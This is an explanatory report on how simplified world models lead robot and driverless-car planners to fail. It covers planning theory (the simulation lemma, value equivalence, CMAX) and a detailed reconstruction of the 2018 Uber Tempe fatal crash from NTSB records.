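# Robot planners that failed because their world models were simplified, and what this says about foundation-model agents

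## How a robot plans, and what its world model leaves out

A world model is a system's representation of itself and its surroundings, together with its way of predicting what happens next. A planner chooses actions by comparing their predicted results. Driverless cars, delivery drones and many warehouse robots combine the two. Every world model leaves things out, and some of these machines have failed because of such an omission even though every sensor and motor worked. Engineers now give the same job to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. It is still unclear how well the older failures predict those of foundation models.

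### The planning loop

Suppose a driverless car is moving at 12 metres a second (about 43 km/h) and a person stands at the kerb 40 metres ahead. Waymo (2020), which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reduces the car's task to four questions: where it is, what is around it, what will happen next and what it should do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical software for answering these questions as a chain of modules, each passing its result to the next.

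Cameras, radar and lidar (which times the return of laser pulses) measure the scene. The car locates itself by matching those measurements against a stored map of kerbs, lane markings and crossings. Perception software groups the measurements into objects, labels the shape at the kerb "pedestrian", and assigns it a position, speed and heading. It estimates the person's motion from a track history, the stored record of their past positions. Prediction software then generates paths the person might take over the next several seconds, such as staying put, walking along the pavement or stepping into the road. The planner compares possible manoeuvres with those paths and picks a manoeuvre, which the control software turns into steering, throttle and braking. This loop repeats many times a second.

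The car cannot safely wait to see whether the person steps into the road. A gentle stop, at 3 m/s², takes 12² / (2 × 3) = 24 metres, so the car must start braking within 16 metres, or 1.3 seconds. A hard stop, at 7 m/s², takes about 10 metres and must begin within 2.5 seconds. If the person steps out later than that, braking alone will not prevent a collision unless the car has already slowed. The car must therefore act on a prediction of what the person may do, and that prediction can only come from its world model. If the model gives some probability to a step into the road, easing off early is probably the best plan. If the model contains no such path, holding speed gets the best score, and the planner picks it without any sign that something is wrong.

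### Why every planner simplifies

Exact planning takes too long. *Lower bounds for motion planning*, a page of Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, recounts Reif's 1979 proof that the general problem of moving a jointed robot past obstacles is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and nobody knows a fast method for the hardest of those. The robot in Reif's proof has many dangling parts that must work their way through a system of tunnels. This is a worst case, and a car is a far simpler body, but the obstacles on a street move and have intentions, whereas Reif's stand still in known places. *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022), a technical survey, calls exact solutions to the car's version intractable in most circumstances. Waymo says a driving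 scene can involve hundreds of objects, each with its own behaviour.

The problem of size would remain even with a faster computer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent inside the world it models must be smaller than that world, and so cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this. It represents the agent as an automaton running inside a larger computation, and shows that an agent of any capacity is in the same position as one that observes only part of an environment with infinitely many states.

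Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts two views. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and cannot perceive the environment's full state or represent the best action for every state. They add that the world grows more complex as computers do. The rival "Platonic representation hypothesis", from Huh and colleagues, is that as larger models learn more tasks, fewer internal solutions fit all of those tasks. On that view, training might converge on the process that generates reality, and the resulting model would carry over to the real world without further work.

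Even if the rival view is right about the largest models, a car cannot run them onboard. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's "teacher" models as too big to make real-time decisions on the vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them.

A world model can often leave things out without harm. The colour of the parked cars doesn't affect whether to brake for the person at the kerb, so a model without it is faster and no worse. From here on, a world model is *coarse* only if it omits distinctions that the right action depends on.

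### Five kinds of simplification

The classification below is this report's own, not an industry standard. It lets readers compare cases from cars, drones and software on the same terms.

A model has *closed categories* when everything in it must belong to one of a fixed list of kinds. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for unknown objects. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US federal accident investigator, the software assumed that any object labelled "other" was standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Someone at the kerb on a skateboard, or bent over a pram, must be given one of these labels, and the later steps of the loop work from that label.

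*Assumed behaviour* can mislead the planner even when an object is labelled correctly, because the planner expects each kind of object to move in a typical way. Waymo's software predicts that pedestrians move more slowly than cyclists but change direction more suddenly. Uber's software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could still extrapolate from the person's measured speed. Designers rely on such patterns because they usually hold, but they can fail when, for example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, drops a phone and turns back for it.

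A model with *missing facts* may represent an object and its habits correctly but lack a particular fact about the place or the day. For example, workers may have closed the pavement just beyond the person at the kerb, who will have to walk in the road. Such gaps usually come from stored maps, which show the street as it was when someone last updated them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the map as one input among several, which lets the onboard computer concentrate on what is new, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign. That helps only if the sensors detect the change and the software gives it more weight than the map.

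*Unchecked beliefs* concern the robot itself. A belief here is a stored value that the planner treats as true, such as the car's speed, a drone's height above the ground, or whether the last command succeeded. Suppose the planner orders gentle braking and computes its next plan as though the car had slowed, but the tyres are sliding on wet leaves. The plan will be wrong even if the model of the person is perfect. The remedy is a second measurement. Waymo's cars have two inertial systems that track the car's motion and cross-check each other. Uber's car continually compared its sensor readings with the map to verify its position.

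In the last kind, *coarse consequences*, the system detects a thing but misjudges the harm of hitting or entering it. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a model that represents only free space would treat that lane as safe, though the right action is to turn round or take another route. Flooded roads, the subject of a robotaxi recall, pose the same problem. A model that scores a pushchair and a wheeled bin at the kerb as equal obstacles also has this fault, but the fault would show only when the car had to choose between them.

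These kinds overlap. A wrong label leads to a wrong expectation, and it can be hard to tell whether a model lacked a fact or lacked any category for it.

### Operating limits and remote assistance

Engineers have two standard ways of coping with what a world model omits. One is to keep the robot away from conditions the model does not cover. Engineers call the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is allowed to run its "operational design domain". Uber's car in Tempe was allowed to drive itself only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, off the highways, by day or night, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. According to the NTSB, the software enforced only the route, and the human operator was responsible for the other conditions. Such limits work only if a person or a mechanism detects when the car has crossed them.

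The other way is to ask a person. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote operator gives to an automated vehicle, its occupants or other road users in response to an event, excluding driving and immediate safety-critical intervention. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that writes best practice for automated vehicles, likewise describes guidance without direct control, which the vehicle can request in circumstances its designers did not provide for. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that has stopped in front of an odd arrangement of cones, but it does little for a car whose model contains nothing odd, because nothing prompts it to send a request.

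### Foundation models and the agents built on them

Language models are foundation models, and so are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A foundation-model agent is a system in which such a model chooses a series of actions, in software or through a robot. For example, an agent told to clear old files from a server lists a directory, issues a command, reads the output and picks the next command. This loop resembles the car's, but nobody has listed the kinds of file or written a rule for how each behaves, and whatever serves as the world model was learned in training.

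Does such a system have a world model at all? A theorem about idealised agents supports the view that competence requires a model of some sort. It shows that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of long-term goals, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its choices. The original proof assumed an agent that observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation and randomised agents, though the reconstruction is less accurate. But the theorem concerns agents more general than most deployed systems, and it does not make the model easy to read.

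After a crash involving a modular car, an investigator can look up the label, track history and predicted path the car assigned to a person at the kerb. An end-to-end system, a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, may not contain any such records. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies this lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for the design.

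Self-driving companies disagree about how far to adopt end-to-end learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates, though Waymo is a competitor and has an interest in saying so. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more favourable. They write that end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular ones by 2024–2025, and that training on millions of hours of driving produced suitable responses to construction zones and emergency vehicles that nobody had programmed. They also concede that a network trained by imitating human drivers can struggle with rare situations, because the data hold few examples or none. A learned system can therefore still leave out something that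 engineers left off the list in a modular one, because its training data seldom contained it.

Waymo's own system falls between the two designs. Its foundation model, which Waymo calls a world model, carries information partly as learned numerical codes and partly as explicit objects and road maps, which other software can check. A vision-language model adds hints about unusual scenes, but Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone. A separate layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. This layer is a runtime check, a mechanism outside the planner that can stop or replace the planner's action while the system runs.

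### Which failures count, and who records them

This report covers a failure only if a public record ties it to what the system modelled or failed to model. It excludes pure sensor faults, such as a dead camera, because they deprive a world model of data but are little evidence of how its designers simplified it. In Tempe, by contrast, the car's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

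Crashes with driver-assistance systems are also left out, because the human driver must stay fully engaged and a crash therefore reflects the driver's attention as well as the software. The records are also weaker, because NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, warns on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that makers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. A test car with a safety operator on board qualifies, because NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, whether or not a safety operator is present, and it includes prototypes.

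Most of the records come from two federal agencies and from the companies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates all US civil aviation accidents, as well as major accidents involving other kinds of transport. It determines probable causes and issues recommendations (*Who We Are and What We Do*). Its reports give the most detail on what a system represented from moment to moment, but its investigators depend on company data. For example, the NTSB built its Tempe timeline from a summary and playback that Uber supplied.

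The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand information about defects, investigate them and make sure that makers recall unsafe vehicles. A maker that finds a safety defect must file a recall report under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015). For equipment, the maker itself describes the defect and gives a chronology of events on the agency's form, *Safety Defect and Noncompliance Report for Equipment*. Neither agency is responsible for robots inside warehouses.

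NHTSA also collects crash reports, which companies must file if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash that meets certain thresholds of injury or damage. Reports of the most serious crashes are due within five days. Although there are many reports, they are of limited use here. A company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the narrative of the crash and whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and without the narrative it is often impossible to tell what role, if any, the world model played. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so the reports can't be used to calculate how often any kind of simplification leads to a crash.

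## Theory: how an error in the model becomes an error in the plan

Suppose a driverless car's model assigns zero probability to a person at the kerb stepping into the road. This error does harm only by affecting the plan the car chooses. Theorems in reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to act from rewards, show that a very small model error can ruin a long plan and that a very large one can be harmless.

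### The simulation lemma

Theorists usually work with a Markov decision process. At every step the system is in one of a list of states, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A plan, or policy, is a fixed rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the total discounted reward it earns on average, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by gᵗ and the discount factor g is slightly below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this value is at most V = 1/(1 − g), which is 10 when g is 0.9 and 100 when g is 0.99. V is roughly the number of steps ahead that still count.

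In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) analysed an algorithm that builds its model as it explores. They proved the simulation lemma to establish how accurate the model had to be before the algorithm could rely on it. If every reward and transition probability is within a certain tolerance of its true value, the model predicts the return of any plan to within a chosen margin. The tolerance shrinks quickly as plans get longer. With discounted rewards, doubling the number of steps divides it by sixteen.

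Later work states the lemma through the discount factor. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the transition error e is a sum of absolute differences. For each possible next state, one takes the gap between its real and its modelled probability, and then adds up the gaps. If the rewards are exact and no state has a transition error above e, the model misjudges the value of a fixed plan by at most

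g × e × V / (2(1 − g)).

If the person at the kerb has a 0.5% chance of stepping out at each time step and the model puts that chance at zero, the probabilities differ by 0.005 for stepping out and 0.005 for staying, so e = 0.01. The formula then gives a maximum misjudgement of 0.45 out of 10 when g = 0.9, and 49.5 out of 100 when g = 0.99. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the planning horizon ten times as long and the possible error 110 times as large. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) highlights this squared dependence on the horizon and adds that errors in the rewards are much less serious.

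Small chances add up over many steps. An event with a 0.5% chance per step has about a 5% chance of happening within ten steps and a 39% chance within a hundred. If the event is permanent, it also eliminates all later rewards.

The formula exaggerates, though, because it counts some of the same probability more than once. With e = 0.03 and g = 0.99 it allows an error of 148.5 when the whole plan cannot be worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how far the real and the predicted futures still overlap after each step. Their bound is

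V − 1/(1 − g(1 − e/2)),

which for e = 0.01 gives 0.43 out of 10 and 33.1 out of 100. They also prove that nobody can improve on it, by constructing a case that reaches it exactly. In robot terms, the case is a machine that earns 1 at every step until it breaks down for good, with a 0.5% chance of breaking down each time. A model without breakdowns values the machine's future at 100, and the true value is 66.9.

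That machine is close to the worst case, since it faces the missing event at every step and never recovers from it. Most omissions do less harm, but a worst-case bound doesn't show how much less. An exact version of the lemma, in Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course, computes the misjudgement itself. It follows the plan through the model and, at each state, multiplies the errors in the transition probabilities by the values of the states they lead to. Errors in states the plan never visits therefore have no effect, and neither do errors that only swap one next state for another of equal value. If the model has the person standing still when they are walking along the pavement, e is 2, the largest it can be, yet holding speed may be worth the same either way.

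The lemma is also of little use for some of the simplifications described earlier. It compares two models with the same list of states, so it does not directly cover a model with closed categories, in which the right state is not on the list. To use it, an engineer must know e, which nobody can measure for every situation on a street. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version that relies on data instead, with one term for the model's error and another for how far the plan departs from the behaviour that produced the data. A model fitted to cautious driving may therefore be accurate on all its test data and still give little assurance about a bold manoeuvre.

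### Why planning makes errors worse

The bound so far assumes a plan fixed in advance, but a planner uses the model to choose its plan. Lobel and Parr show that the loss can then be twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best plan by the full bound and overvalue an inferior plan by the same amount, leading the planner to choose the inferior one.

A planner can overestimate the plan it chooses even when its model is right on average. Suppose it compares ten manoeuvres that are each actually worth 50. The model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the others, so the errors average out to zero. But the planner picks the manoeuvre with the highest estimate, which is 60 unless all ten estimates are too low. The probability of that is 1 in 1,024, so the planner almost always expects 60 and gets 50.

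Smith and Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 article on decision analysis. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates of those values are unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. The expected disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some faulty simulation results but did not change this pattern.

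A plan can turn out worse than predicted and still be the best one available. In the example with ten manoeuvres, the planner's choice loses nothing because all ten are equally good. A real planner's errors are also not independent, because one model produces all the estimates. If that model scores every manoeuvre 10 too high, the ranking is still correct.

A coarse world model can pass a test of average accuracy and still fail in use, because loss comes from errors that favour the wrong plan. Suppose a planner has ten manoeuvres to choose from. Nine are worth 50 each, and the model estimates them exactly. The tenth passes close beside a burning vehicle and is worth 0, but the model represents only free space and scores it at 55. The average error over the ten is 5.5, yet the planner picks the tenth every time and loses 50.

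Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is an early example with a learned model. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of a video game. The agent found ways to move that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, but these didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploit harder by adding randomness to the imitation.

### When a coarse model loses little or nothing

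If every omission were this dangerous, no robot could plan at all. Two lines of theory explain why many omissions are safe.

One of them concerns state abstraction, which means merging states so that the planner has fewer to consider. Merging only states that are identical in every relevant way is safe but seldom useful, because few real situations are identical. Checking whether states are identical can also require solving the original problem first, which defeats the purpose, as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman therefore studied merging states that are only nearly alike, for example because each action has almost the same value in both, in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017). They proved guarantees on the quality of the resulting behaviour for four such ways of merging. In their experiments,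 merging made the problems simpler and the loss in quality stayed within bounds.

A designer can choose how alike two states must be for the model to treat them as the same. A looser standard makes planning faster but less accurate. Two parked cars of different colours are alike by almost any standard. A pushchair and a wheeled bin of the same size are alike in shape, but far from alike if the standard is how bad it would be to hit them. The guarantee holds only if the designer chose the right standard and the states really meet it.

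The other line of theory concerns the purpose of a model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) starts from the Bellman update, the basic calculation in this kind of planning, which sets the value of a state to the reward available now plus g times the average value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of plans and value estimates, if they produce the same updates, even if they differ in everything else. A model can therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect the updates without any loss of performance. Grimm argues that this explains the success of several learning systems, including the game-playing program MuZero.

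Model builders have often trained for general accuracy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) argues that classical methods ignore how the model will be used, and so may waste effort on irrelevant parts of the environment. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr's result rules out a tighter bound, so further gains have to come from changing what the model learns to get right.

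These results show that the lemma can be too pessimistic for a robot whose job doesn't change. A robot that carries boxes along flat aisles can safely ignore which boxes are fragile. If it is then assigned to stack boxes, the same model is too coarse. Value equivalence holds only for a stated set of plans and value estimates, and a new task may require others.

### Why agents with many goals need a model

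Foundation-model agents are meant to take on tasks that nobody listed in advance. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that agents with a wide range of long-term goals must have a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

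In this setting, a goal is a sequence of things to bring about in order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best chance any agent could have. This definition does not depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

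The proof recovers the model by offering the agent choices. Imagine a door that opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter tells a robot to press button A and then have the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or else to press button B and have it open more than k times. When k is small, B is the better bet, and when k is large, A is. A perfectly competent robot switches from B to A at k = 6, and 6/20 is 0.3. Its first button press has revealed the probability, whether or not the robot stores that number anywhere. By repeating this for every state and action, the experimenter obtains a complete model of the environment. For a transition with true probability p, the error is at most

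√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often, but its error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. For an agent that comes within 10% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of one half. For an event with a probability of 0.005, the error can be as large as 0.0105, so the model could assign it a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn every low-probability transition. An omission of just that size reduced the breakdown-prone machine's value by a third. An agent can therefore be general and competent by this definition while its model omits the rare event that causes a crash.

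The theorem has several other limits:

- The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities must not change over time. A street with new roadworks breaks the last condition, and a fatal collision breaks the condition that every state can be reached again.
- Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are exempt. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.
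- The proof establishes that the agent's choices encode a model. It does not establish that the agent uses one to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to partial observation and randomised agents, but it still defines goals by the real state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This exception could matter in practice, because developers often judge an agent by its sensor readings or logs.

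The method can work even when agents are imperfect. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Later experiments, including one on taxi routes, test whether large trained networks hold models this coherent.

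Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which environment it is in and must work this out from experience, so everything it knows about that environment has to be in its memory.

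### Planning with a model known to be wrong

Some roboticists accept that the model will be wrong and look for ways to plan with it anyway. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, an algorithm for doing this. The robot plans a path with its model, takes one step and compares the result with the prediction. If the two differ, CMAX doesn't change the model's predictions, but it records that action in that state as unreliable and gives it a cost equal to the total number of states. A path that avoids recorded actions and never repeats a state can't cost more than that, so the planner chooses such a path if one reaches the goal. In large problems, CMAX also penalises the same action in nearby states.

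Vemula and colleagues prove that a robot using CMAX will reach its goal in a number of steps no greater than the square of the number of states. The main condition is that the robot always has a path to the goal that avoids every action it has found to be unreliable. As with the simulation lemma, performance in practice was far better than the worst case. In a simulated grid of 10,000 cells, the upper bound is 100 million steps, but with unmodelled ice on 40% of the cells, the robot needed 231 on average.

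The researchers also tried CMAX on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Its model treated a heavy dumbbell as light, so the planner tried to lift it over an obstacle, and the arm reached the limit of its strength. After recording the failed lifts, the robot carried the dumbbell behind the obstacle instead. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light wooden block. In another test, the researchers disabled a shoulder joint without changing the model, and the arm still reached its target using the other joints. CMAX succeeded in all ten simulated trials of this kind, while a method that corrected its model as it went succeeded in three.

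CMAX does worse when most of the model is wrong. With ice on 80% of the grid, it needed 2,869 steps, while a method that learned without a model needed 996. A follow-up, *CMAX++* (2020), replaces the condition that a path free of known errors must exist with the assumption that the model never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. Its guarantee covers tasks the robot repeats.

For a car, the greater difficulty is that CMAX discovers an error only by acting on it. The PR2 could fail to lift a dumbbell and try again, but a car can't learn this way that a pedestrian will step out. CMAX also detects an error only if the robot's state records the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes. The PR2 noticed its error because its model tracked the height of the arm, and a robot whose model had no variable for height would have missed it.

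A robot can do better if it can predict where its model is unreliable. McConachie, Power and colleagues (2020), in *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model*, studied planners that run faster by discarding information about the system, so the simplified model sometimes mispredicts what an action will do. Mitrano, McConachie and Berenson (2021), in *Learning where to trust unreliable models in an unstructured world*, applied the idea to rope. They first learned a simple model of a rope moving in open space. They then trained a classifier to predict where that model holds, using a limited set of examples in which the rope touched obstacles. The planner keeps to those situations where the model is predicted to hold, and a recovery procedure takes over if the robot ends up outside them.

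Newman's University of Michigan article, *Helping robots learn what they can and can't do in new situations*, reports that this method succeeded 84% of the time at dragging a rope to a target among obstacles, compared with 18% for a detailed model that the planner relied on everywhere. The simpler model did better because the robot could identify where to stop relying on it. In other demonstrations, the method moved a phone cable and handled hoses and straps under a car bonnet. It can bring the cable to the phone but not plug it in, since that requires the kind of contact it avoids. Newman adds that the robot needs separate safety constraints while it explores.

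Faroni, Odesco and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling*, use the estimate of reliability during the search for a plan. Their robot arm poured dyed water from a wine bottle to fill a container to within 2.5 percentage points of a set level. They fitted models to between 5 and 40 example pours, using a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Their planner steers away from uncertain pours. They compared it with a standard planner and with a simple cautious one, which assumes that an uncertain pour will deliver more water than predicted. Each planner made 30 attempts with each model.

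| Example pours behind the model | Standard planner | Cautious planner | Planner that avoids uncertain pours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 64% | 97% | 97% |

The standard planner tended to overfill the container, which can't be undone by pouring again. Both alternatives avoided most of these failures with the same poor models, but they needed more pours. With the ten-pour model, the new planner averaged 2.75 pours, compared with 1.65 for the standard planner. Simple caution did about as well as the new method. Faroni and colleagues argue that caution works here because there is only one quantity to overestimate, and that in most problems it isn't always safer to err in the same direction.

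The success depends on the estimated uncertainty being high where the model is wrong. Mitrano and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates based on training data do not account for situations missing from that data. The pouring experiment did not test this, because Faroni and colleagues left different container shapes to future work.

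## Two crash investigations: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. Investigators found no faulty sensors in either car, and each car had detected the woman more than five seconds before hitting her. Both failures are unusually well documented because the cars' logs recorded how the software classified each woman and where it predicted she would go.

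### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was traveling at about 44 mph in the right-hand of two lanes on a dry, lit road, with one operator in the driver's seat. The woman came from the median on the car's left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

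| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
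| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Going by the lane widths in the report, she walked about 9 metres straight across the road between the first detection and the impact, at a brisk average of 1.6 metres a second. The software never predicted that path. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would either stand still or travel up the road in the next lane, and neither would have put her in the car's way.

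Three design choices explain most of this. One was that whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Each time it relabelled the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object with no measurable motion. At 4.2 seconds, for example, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle" and the software predicted that she would stay where she was, although she had walked about 1.6 metres since the lidar first detected her.

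Uber had also designed the system to treat objects labelled "other" as stationary. This mattered most 1.5 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was already partly in the car's lane. The planner chose to steer round her on the right, which would have worked for a stationary object. But she was walking from left to right, so the plan took the car towards where she was heading, and within 0.3 seconds it was no longer possible.

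Finally, the software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It is harder to tell how much this mattered. The NTSB's technical report on the car's automation states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report repeats this, but its analysis also says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty of identifying objects. If that explanation is right, adding a jaywalking goal would not have helped by itself, because the software assigned that kind of goal only to pedestrians and never classified her as one.

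Discarding the track history was probably the worst of the three choices, because the history could have compensated for the other two. Even without an explicit goal, the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block if it had measured the person's speed under a constant label. An unknown object that has moved steadily sideways for three seconds will probably keep doing so. The CMAX algorithm described earlier finds errors in its model by comparing each prediction with what happens next. Uber's software predicted several times that the woman would stand still, and each time she kept walking, but the next change of label discarded the history needed for such a comparison.

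### When the car had to brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the danger remained after that second, the car applied maximum braking only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

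These limits determine the latest moment at which the car could have started braking and still stopped in time. At 45 mph it covers 20.1 metres a second. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ reaches 7 m/s² after 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. During that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels

20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 = 25.9 metres.

The car then needs 15.2²/(2 × 7) = 16.5 metres to stop from 15.2 m/s at a constant 7 m/s². The total is 42.4 metres, or 2.1 seconds of driving at the original speed. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, 0.9 seconds too late.

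The calculation assumes that the car holds 45 mph until it brakes, that the brakes respond instantly, and that the car must stop completely before reaching her. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn, and using its recorded speeds moves the deadline for braking to about 2.2 seconds before impact. At either deadline, the software had classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the left lane, a path that did not require the car to brake.

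The one-second suppression made little difference under Uber's other limits. The car was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began. If it had started braking then, with deceleration increasing at only 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. The limits made a bigger difference. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, it would have stopped from 43 mph in just under 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

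Slowing down can also be enough to avoid someone who is walking out of the car's way. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walk. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, and in 17 of the simulations the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk in a straight line, and Volvo's pedestrian system was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated braking began. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before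 hitting it.

Uber turned off Volvo's system, which was a runtime check, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. With it off, only the operator could brake the car independently of Uber's own world model.

### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. Her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she failed to monitor the road and the driving system. As contributing factors, the NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of protection against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to Uber's poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by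 drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

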